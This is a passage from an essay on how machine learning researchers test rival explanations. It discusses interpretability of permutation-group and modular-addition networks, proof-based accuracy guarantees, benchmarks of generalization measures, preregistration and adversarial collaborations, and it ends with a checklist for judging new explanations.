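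Wu and colleagues found that each hidden unit has both of the properties that the earlier groups described. The 4 × 4 matrices act on five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, one for each item, and every permutation moves the points as it moves the items. With four items, the points are the corners of a tetrahedron. If b and b′ are two of the points and **a** is a fixed direction, a hidden unit receives

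b · ρ(x)**a** − **a** · ρ(y)b′

from the inputs x and y. Undoing x moves b to some point p, and applying y moves b′ to some point q, so this equals **a** · (p − q). It is zero if p and q are the same point, which happens when the combination xy moves b′ to b. The numbers in the coset example are the values of **a** · p for the five points.

Each input's contribution is therefore a weighted sum of the entries of one matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues reported, and it takes only five values, as the coset account implies. Wu and colleagues proved that a function with both properties must have this form. The coset account alone doesn't explain why each unit uses a single representation, and the matrix account doesn't explain how ReLU units could do the multiplication.

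The unified account also explains why networks in the earlier experiments learned one of the two 4 × 4 representations of five-item permutations much more often than the other. The more common representation's smallest set of points has five members, so a complete circuit needs 5² = 25 of the 128 hidden units. The other's smallest set has ten, so a complete circuit needs 10² = 100. Chughtai and colleagues had already published these frequencies, but Wu and colleagues don't use them in the steps they describe for finding the structure. The frequencies are therefore use-novel evidence in Zahar's sense.

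### Turning an explanation into a proof

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues used a method from Gross and colleagues that uses an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy for the network. A program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. For each pair of inputs, the program computes a lower limit M on the right answer's lead over the others in the idealised network, and an upper limit L on how much the differences between the real and idealised networks could reduce that lead.

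If M is 10 and L is 7, the real network must answer correctly. If L is 12, the program can't guarantee a correct answer, so it counts the pair as a failure even though the real network may get it right. The share of pairs with M > L is the guaranteed accuracy. A false explanation can't raise this figure above the true accuracy, because L includes the effect of every difference between the two networks.

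Running the network on all 14,400 pairs also gives a perfect guarantee, without any explanation, so the score has a second part, the program's running time. In the unified account, the idealised network's lead is the same for every pair, so one run is enough to find M. The total work grows with the square of the number of group elements, whereas the work of checking every pair grows with the cube.

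Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the group of permutations of five items. The coset account couldn't guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network. The unified account guaranteed 50.4% on average and took 0.75 seconds, while checking every pair of inputs guaranteed 100% and took 2.20 seconds. Wu and colleagues report no separate score for the matrix account, but say they couldn't get a useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

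The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half the networks and zero for most of the others. Wu and colleagues inspected the networks and found that 45% did not fit their explanation. In some, the direction **a** differed between units that should have shared it, and in others some pairs of points had no unit. Among the networks that did fit, the average guarantee was 91.7%. The share that did not fit was 48% for the group of permutations of four items and 78% for the group of even permutations of five items.

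A score of zero is much weaker evidence against an explanation than a high score is for it. All 100 networks had units that were nearly constant on cosets, so the coset account describes something real. But it doesn't specify which numbers the units assign to the cosets or what the output weights should be, so the program had to assume the worst about both. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been too pessimistic and that translating an informal explanation into a proof requires judgement. The unified account's zeros were useful because they led the researchers to networks they had not understood.

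### The clock and the pizza

A similar dispute arose over modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had found an algorithm that adds angles, as the hands of a clock do. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named this algorithm the "clock" and reported that some networks use a different one, the "pizza", which places the two numbers on a circle and takes the midpoint between them.

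On a clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies in the direction of 3, and the midpoint of 8 and 10 lies in the direction of 9, directly opposite. Both pairs add up to 6 modulo 12. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so finding the line gives the answer. The method fails for opposite numbers such as 1 and 7, whose midpoint is the centre itself, where all the lines meet. With w = 2πk/p for addition modulo p, the two algorithms score an answer c as

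clock: cos(w(a + b − c)), and

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is 0.87 for 2 and 4 and zero for 1 and 7. The scores therefore depend on the distance between the inputs in the pizza but not in the clock, so measuring this dependence can help tell the two apart. Zhong and colleagues measured it in two transformers that added modulo 59, on a scale where 0 means the right answer's score depends only on a − b. A network with ordinary attention scored 0.85, and one with fixed, equal attention weights scored 0.17. When they kept only one circle of the second network's embeddings, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula 75%.

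"The Clock and the Pizza" then varies the strength of attention and finds a sharp change from the pizza algorithm to the clock as attention gets stronger. The paper suggests this is because the clock needs to multiply two signals, which attention can do, while the pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLU units supply easily. The two algorithms don't cover every network, since only about a third of the paper's one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in the circles that both require.

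Two 2025 papers argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are the same. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* reports that both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after division by several others. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, units with frequency 15 respond most strongly to about every fourth number, since the modulus is 59 and 59/15 ≈ 3.9. Each frequency therefore narrows down the possible answers, and several together leave only one.

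Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, compare the shape of the signals that enter the hidden units. Suppose that each unit receives

cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ′).

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues prove that if the phases φ and φ′ are always equal, the signals of all units with the same frequency form a flat disc, as the pizza explanation predicts. If φ and φ′ vary independently, the signals form a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. In both networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation, which fits the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock could exist in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

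This is good evidence that the two networks give their hidden units the same kind of signal, but the difference in behaviour that Zhong and colleagues measured remains. With only one circle kept, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between its inputs, while the other network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. Either the later stages differ, or the remaining 1% of the variation matters. One test would be to replace the hidden units' inputs in the supposed clock network with an exact disc. If the network's accuracy still didn't depend on the difference between its own inputs, the cause would have to be in the later stages.

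### Whether a network has only one explanation

The arguments so far assume that each network has one correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks that compute simple logical functions and are small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. In every case they found more than one explanation that met the field's usual criteria. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could match the network under interventions, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network.

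A hand-built example shows how this can happen. Take a network with two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, that should output 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Let its hidden units be

h₁ = ReLU(A + B) and h₂ = ReLU(A + B − 1),

and its output h₁ − 2h₂, with anything above one half counting as a yes. One person says that h₁ counts the ones and the output subtracts two if there are two. Another says that h₁ detects whether there is at least one, h₂ detects whether there are two, and the output means "at least one but not both". Both descriptions are right for all four inputs.

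Interventions don't distinguish the two descriptions if we compare only yes-or-no answers. Suppose we give the network A = 0 and B = 1 but set h₁ to 2, the value it would have if both inputs were 1. The output is then 2, and both descriptions predict a yes. Only the first also predicts the number 2, so it does better under a stricter criterion that compares exact outputs. Two explanations can therefore fit equally well under one criterion but not under another, so researchers need to say which one they used.

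Proof-based scoring is one such stricter criterion, but it can also produce ties. Wu and colleagues describe their formula in two ways, as a comparison of points and as a flat boundary that separates the identity matrix from the matrices of all other group elements. Any program built from the formula will give both descriptions the same score. One can then keep both and use whichever makes a problem easier. The coset account and the unified account are not equivalent in this way, because the unified account specifies weights that the coset account leaves open.

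### What the scores cannot measure

The method needs a task with a definite right answer for every input and an explanation that covers the whole network. The five-item group meets the first condition, and the unified account met the second for about half of the networks. A language model meets neither condition. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts, and most have no single correct continuation. Checking them all is infeasible, so a shorter proof would be most valuable here. But the program must allow for every difference between the real network and the idealised one, so any part the explanation leaves out loosens the guarantee.

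The guarantee also covers only accuracy. Wu and colleagues tried two ways of adapting it to the loss, and neither gave a meaningful limit.

The method can't test explanations of training because the program receives only the finished weights. Suppose one researcher thinks a network grokked because its weight norm fell, and another thinks it grokked because the general circuit was more efficient. If they agree on how the finished network adds, they will submit the same explanation and get the same score. Scoring the network at several points during training would show when the final algorithm becomes good enough for a guarantee. That would date the change more rigorously than a curve of test accuracy, but it would not show which cause was responsible.

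## Why rivals are seldom dropped and which working practices help

Researchers have refuted many specific claims about grokking and in-context learning, but they have rarely abandoned the explanations behind those claims. Commentators blame how easy it is to propose new explanations, the way conferences reward papers, and a logical weakness that affects every test of a hypothesis. The evidence for these causes is uneven, and the remedies have had mixed results.

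### Low costs and missing credit

Grokking can be studied in small networks that take little compute to train, which helps to explain why there are so many papers about it. This does not explain why so few of them compare explanations, because testing one explanation against a single rival uses the same small networks.

The usual explanation for why rivals are seldom dropped is that researchers get little credit for testing between them. Nakkiran and Belkin (2022), in *Incentivizing Empirical Science in Machine Learning*, argue that the main conferences support papers that prove a theorem or improve an application, and discourage experiments that do neither. At the time, the latest NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR had no subject area for scientific work without theorems and no guidance for reviewing it. Reviewers of such work also often asked for better performance or a theoretical justification. Herrmann,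 Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning*, completely agree with this argument.

Nakkiran and Belkin call this evidence "folklore". Anyone can check that the subject areas are missing, but they give no figures on how reviewers treat such papers. Their complaint also covers experimental papers that propose new explanations, so it doesn't show that reviewers prefer papers that propose explanations to papers that compare them. Their advice that reviewers should not criticise a surprising experiment for failing to explain its result is more revealing. If reviewers do expect an explanation, researchers who find something odd have a reason to attach one, however little they have tested it.

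Another obstacle is reluctance to use other people's theories. The psychologist Walter Mischel joked that psychologists treat them like toothbrushes, because no self-respecting person wants to use someone else's. Machine learning has a similar problem. Nakkiran and Belkin observe that deep learning has no dominant framework, and that researchers from statistics, physics and cognitive science each bring their own frameworks and reach results that can be inconsistent. Better reviewing would not fix this, because groups that never study the same networks have little to compare.

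### Background assumptions that absorb a failure

Even a researcher who wants to refute a rival explanation faces the Duhem–Quine problem, named after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A hypothesis H predicts an observation O only together with background assumptions about the equipment and the setting:

H and A₁ and … and Aₙ together imply O.

When a prediction fails, at least one of the statements used to derive it is false, but logic alone isn't enough to tell which. Astronomers met this problem twice in the nineteenth century. Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, so they assumed that an unseen planet was pulling it, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, some of them assumed another planet, Vulcan, which doesn't exist. Both assumptions protected Newton's theory, and astronomers could test them only by looking for the planet.

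*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar difficulty in deep learning. An obvious way to test whether a low value of some quantity makes networks generalise is to penalise that quantity during training. If the penalty doesn't help, the hypothesis could still be true, because the penalty may have made training so difficult that the quantity never fell, or the training algorithm may already have been keeping it low. Defenders of the weight-norm account of grokking use the second excuse when they appeal to a hidden regulariser.

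Particle physicists limit such excuses by measuring how much the background can vary. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, recommend their method, which scores each possible size of effect, μ, by

L(μ, ν) = P(x; μ, ν) · P(z; ν).

Here x is the result of the main experiment, ν is everything else that could affect it, such as the optimiser or the starting weights, and z is a separate set of measurements of ν. Differences in ν could still account for an explanation's failed prediction, but the explanation becomes less probable if the required value of ν is far from the measured one.

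As an invented example, suppose one explanation predicts that an intervention will shorten the grokking delay by 1,000 updates, a rival predicts no change, and the observed reduction is 200. Suppose too that irrelevant details of the set-up shift the delay by a normally distributed amount. If the standard deviation of that shift is 200 updates, the result is about 1,800 times as probable under the rival. If it is 1,000 updates, the result is only 1.35 times as probable under the rival, and supporters of both explanations can reasonably keep them. Forde and Paganini expect many machine learning experiments to resemble the second case.

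Supporters can also narrow a claim after it fails, as some did with the Bayesian account of in-context learning. An older explanation, that networks generalise because training finds flat minima, shows how a revised claim can be tested again. A solution is sharp if small changes to its weights raise the training loss a lot, and flat if they don't. Keskar and colleagues reported in 2017 that training on large batches led to sharper solutions that did worse on new data.

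Critics objected that sharpness can change while the network's outputs stay the same. For example, a network might multiply its input by w₁w₂, where the correct multiplier is 1 and the loss is (w₁w₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) produce the same outputs, but the sharpness, measured as the greatest curvature of the loss, is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Researchers responded by measuring sharpness relative to the size of the weights. This change would have been of little use without a test that the new definition could fail.

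### Forty measures on the same networks

Jiang and colleagues ran such a test on more than 40 measures that are supposed to be lower when a network's generalisation gap (its test error minus its training error) is smaller. Most papers proposing such measures had studied only a few models. Jiang and colleagues varied seven training settings, with three values for each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 image classifiers. Repeats and a second set of images brought the total to more than 10,000. They stopped training when the loss reached 0.01, because otherwise the training loss alone would have helped to predict the gap.

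They scored each measure by Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that it ranks correctly minus the share that it ranks wrongly. This score can mislead, because a measure that reflected only a network's depth, and guessed among networks of equal depth, would get 0.362. They therefore also computed τ within groups of networks that differed in only one setting, averaged it for each setting, and then averaged over the seven settings. The depth measure gets 0.11 on this second score, Ψ.

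| Measure | τ | Ψ |
|---|---|---|
| Bound based on each layer's largest stretching factor (spectral bound) | −0.537 | −0.434 |
| Distance of the weights from their starting point | −0.263 | −0.341 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.052 |
| Path norm (adds up the weights along every route through the network) | 0.373 | 0.311 |
| Sharpness, original version | 0.400 | 0.398 |
| Sharpness relative to the size of the weights | 0.484 | 0.516 |
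| The true gap, with random errors of about two percentage points | 0.714 | 0.487 |

The spectral bound, which comes from a theoretical guarantee, ranked networks in the wrong order more often than not. The new definition of sharpness did better than the old one, so the repair passed a test it could have failed. The weight norm was almost useless for ranking these networks, which counts against treating a small norm as a general sign of good generalisation. This doesn't refute the weight-norm account of grokking, which concerns timing within a single run.

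An average can still hide failures. The original sharpness measure had a Ψ of 0.398, but it scored −0.359 when only dropout varied (dropout switches off random units during training), ranking about two thirds of those pairs wrongly. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory is only as strong as its weakest part, and proposes scoring each measure by its error in the worst environment, such as one particular change of width or learning rate. A measure that is always right in nine environments and always wrong in one has an average error of 10% and a worst-case error of 100%.

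They applied this standard to 24 measures and more than 1.6 million pairs of experiments. No measure did better than a coin flip, because each one failed completely under at least one intervention. When settings were examined one at a time, most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data. All of them were less reliable for changes in width and depth, and measures based on norms did best when the learning rate changed. The worst-case standard is so strict that even a quantity that is one of several causes would fail it, since changing another cause would alter the gap in a way the quantity doesn't reflect. The standard is mainly useful for showing where each measure stops working.

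Two generalization measures that did fairly well on average in 2019 have since shown weaknesses. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*, computed the first, the path norm, for a standard image network as they increased its training data. With one optimiser, it started at about 100,000 and fell steadily. With another at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and had no steady trend. Cutting that optimiser's learning rate to a tenth brought it back above 100,000. The test error hardly changed. The second, a PAC-Bayes measure (a bound based on how well a network tolerates random changes to its weights), was more stable but gave almost the same values for three image sets of very different difficulty. Zhang and Louis want everyone who proposes a measure to run such checks.

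Researchers keep proposing new measures, including *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) and a flatness measure for convolutional networks in *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026). Another benchmark, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026), compares measures when the test inputs differ systematically from the training inputs. The shared comparison has made it much harder to support a measure with a few favourable examples, but it has not reduced the number of measures. The same approach would suit grokking, because researchers could train thousands of small networks with little compute and record every proposed cause in each.

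### Predictions fixed in advance

Shared cases help less if authors choose their hypothesis after seeing which one fits, then present it as a prediction. Psychologists call this HARKing, for "hypothesizing after the results are known". *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) reports that 54% of more than 2,000 psychologists in a 2012 survey admitted to it, but the survey's own table shows 27% in one group and 35% in another that had an incentive to answer truthfully. Nobody knows the share in machine learning, though *Perspectives* notes that a similar survey would be easy to run.

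Registered reports are meant to prevent HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). Reviewers assess the hypothesis and method before the experiment, and the journal publishes the result whether or not it supports the hypothesis. Forde and Paganini cite a study of 127 registered reports in biomedicine and psychology, 61% of which had negative results. This suggests that the format helps negative results get published, though researchers may also choose it for riskier hypotheses. Forde and Paganini proposed a machine learning workshop that would use this format.

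NeurIPS hosted a pre-registration workshop in 2020 and another in 2021. In *The pre-registration workshop*, authors submitted a protocol without results, so reviewers had to judge entries on their arguments and experimental design. *The pre-registration experiment* argues that rewarding only positive results makes groups waste effort repeating each other's unpublished failures. The organisers called the 2020 pilot successful, but its aim was broader than choosing between explanations. For example, the first paper in its PMLR proceedings, *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, presents a new network for 3D scans.

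Preregistration is also easier to evade in deep learning than in medicine, because a grokking run can take minutes and a researcher could run the experiment before registering it. Even so, a threshold fixed in advance can protect honest researchers from their own bias, as Truong's did in the rescaling test.

Collecting forecasts is an easier safeguard. Nakkiran and Belkin call an experiment surprising if a reasonable fraction of experts, closer to 20% than to 99%, would predict its result wrongly. Asking supporters of each explanation to predict the result beforehand would also show whether the explanations imply different results.

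### Checklists, badges and workshops

Jeffares and van der Schaar list questions for authors to ask themselves while they work. Several are relevant to rival explanations, such as what the explanation predicts beyond the original set-up, whether the authors have controlled for the initial weight scale and the choice of metric, and where their findings agree and disagree with earlier work. The list is sensible, but using it is voluntary and authors judge their own answers. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* similarly criticizes reproducibility checklists in machine learning because their requirements are never binding.

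After one journal began to award badges for good practice, the share of its papers with public data rose from 3% to 39%. An editor can easily check whether data are public, but checking whether a comparison with a rival explanation was fair would be much harder. A badge for testing a named rival would therefore need a referee who knows that rival well, perhaps one of its supporters.

Workshops have given researchers a place to present refutations and second thoughts. Computer vision researchers held one on negative results in 2017, and a series on retrospectives began in 2019. By its 2020 edition, ML Retrospectives' *ML-RSA @ NeurIPS 2020* (2020), the focus had moved to surveys and meta-analyses. Such events have limited influence on careers, and Nakkiran and Belkin cite the number of workshops on scientific investigation as evidence that the main conferences don't support this work. They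 propose a best-paper award for experimental science that would recognise refuting a conjecture, among other contributions. Jeffares and van der Schaar have since brought criticism to a main conference programme, in a session of position papers at ICML in July 2025, but a position paper doesn't test an explanation.

### Rivals who design the test together

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories design an experiment together and agree beforehand which results would count against each theory. The Cogitate Consortium published a prominent example in *Nature* in 2025, testing two theories of consciousness. Integrated information theory ties consciousness to highly interconnected activity, mainly at the back of the brain. Global neuronal workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely, with the prefrontal cortex playing a central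 part.

The first theory predicts that areas at the back of the brain will stay active and synchronised for as long as a picture is visible. The second predicts that the prefrontal cortex will show a burst of activity when the picture appears and another when it disappears. Researchers committed to neither theory worked with supporters of both to register the predictions and how to interpret them. They then ran the experiment, recording brain activity in 256 people with three methods.

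Each theory got some predictions right and others wrong. Activity in visual areas did last as long as the picture, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation. The prefrontal cortex carried some information about what people saw, but the second burst was mostly missing. Neither side gave up its theory, partly because of the Duhem–Quine problem: supporters could still question whether the methods were sensitive enough. The collaboration did not settle the dispute, but each theory has now failed on predictions that its own supporters had agreed in advance would matter.

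Machine learning came close to a joint test in 2019, when critics of the adversarial-examples paper published their own experiments and the authors replied. The two sides had not agreed on predictions beforehand, so the authors could later say they had never meant to make certain claims. A joint test of grokking could go further than the consciousness study because the experiments are quick. Supporters of the lazy-to-rich and softmax accounts could agree beforehand on how much of the effect of output scale each account predicts will remain when StableMax replaces the softmax. If one side then blamed a background assumption for a failed prediction, the two sides could test that assumption within days.

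### Reasons to keep several explanations

Sometimes several explanations survive because more than one is true. Jeffares and van der Schaar give the example of deep ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks and work very well. One explanation is that averaging cancels the errors of weak models. Another is that the ensemble respects symmetries in the data that a single network doesn't. A third is that training the networks separately implicitly optimises a loss for the whole ensemble. These explanations can all be true because they concern different aspects of the method's success.

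Explanations can also be right under different conditions. Dziugaite and colleagues illustrate this with a support vector machine, a linear classifier that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. When there are far more training examples than input features, any boundary that fits the data will probably generalise, so the margin hardly matters. When the number of features grows and the classifier still generalises, the large number of examples relative to features no longer explains why, and the margin becomes important. Someone who tested only one of these cases could wrongly discard the explanation that applies in the other.

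An experiment can still test the claim that several causes contribute. Suppose a network groks after a delay of 10,000 updates. The delay falls to 6,000 without cause A and to 7,000 without cause B. If removing both leaves 3,000, the effects add up. If removing both leaves 6,000, B probably works only through A. Such experiments need four conditions instead of two, which is practical for small networks.

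Dropping an explanation at its first failure would also be unwise, because most explanations start out incomplete. The circuit-efficiency account of grokking, for example, predicted ungrokking but could not predict the data set size at which it would occur. It is better to lower the probability of an explanation after a failed test and record the failure. But supporters may forget the record, and the next reader may then trust the explanation as if it had never failed.

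Some disputes may not be worth settling. Jeffares and van der Schaar argue that grokking rarely appears in realistic training, and they cite Jonathan Frankle, who helped propose the lottery ticket hypothesis but no longer thinks people should work on it as a research area. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that a long-standing general theory already covers double descent and related effects, which also occur in classical statistical models. If so, they need no special explanation. The case for leaving disputes unsettled is weaker for in-context learning, because people use it whenever they put examples in a prompt.

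Usefulness is hard to predict, but Jeffares and van der Schaar reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one. Researchers can therefore leave the choice between two explanations of a minor effect unresolved without claiming that the evidence supports both equally.

### A checklist for judging a new explanation

1. What exactly does the paper explain? "In-context learning" may mean copying a label or inferring a new rule, and "grokking" may mean a delay or a sudden jump.
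2. Can you measure the proposed cause without looking at the result it is supposed to produce?
3. Which of the supporting facts did the authors know when they built the explanation? Give credit for those only if the explanation would have been hard to fit to different facts.
4. Does the paper name a rival and describe an experiment for which the two predict different results? If not, the new explanation may only be the old one in other words.
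5. Did the authors change the proposed cause, or only watch it change along with test accuracy?
6. What else did the intervention change? For weight decay, expect a long answer.
7. Is there a control that should fail, such as removing random components of the same size?
8. Do the authors claim that the cause is necessary, sufficient or one of several contributors, and does the experiment match that claim?
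9. How much of the effect does the cause account for, compared with the variation between random starting points?
10. Where does the explanation fail? Look for the worst setting as well as the average, and be suspicious if the authors tried only one.
11. Did the authors decide beforehand what would count against them? A dated public plan is better evidence of this than a sentence in the paper.
12. If an earlier version failed, what does the new version predict that the old one didn't, and has anyone checked?
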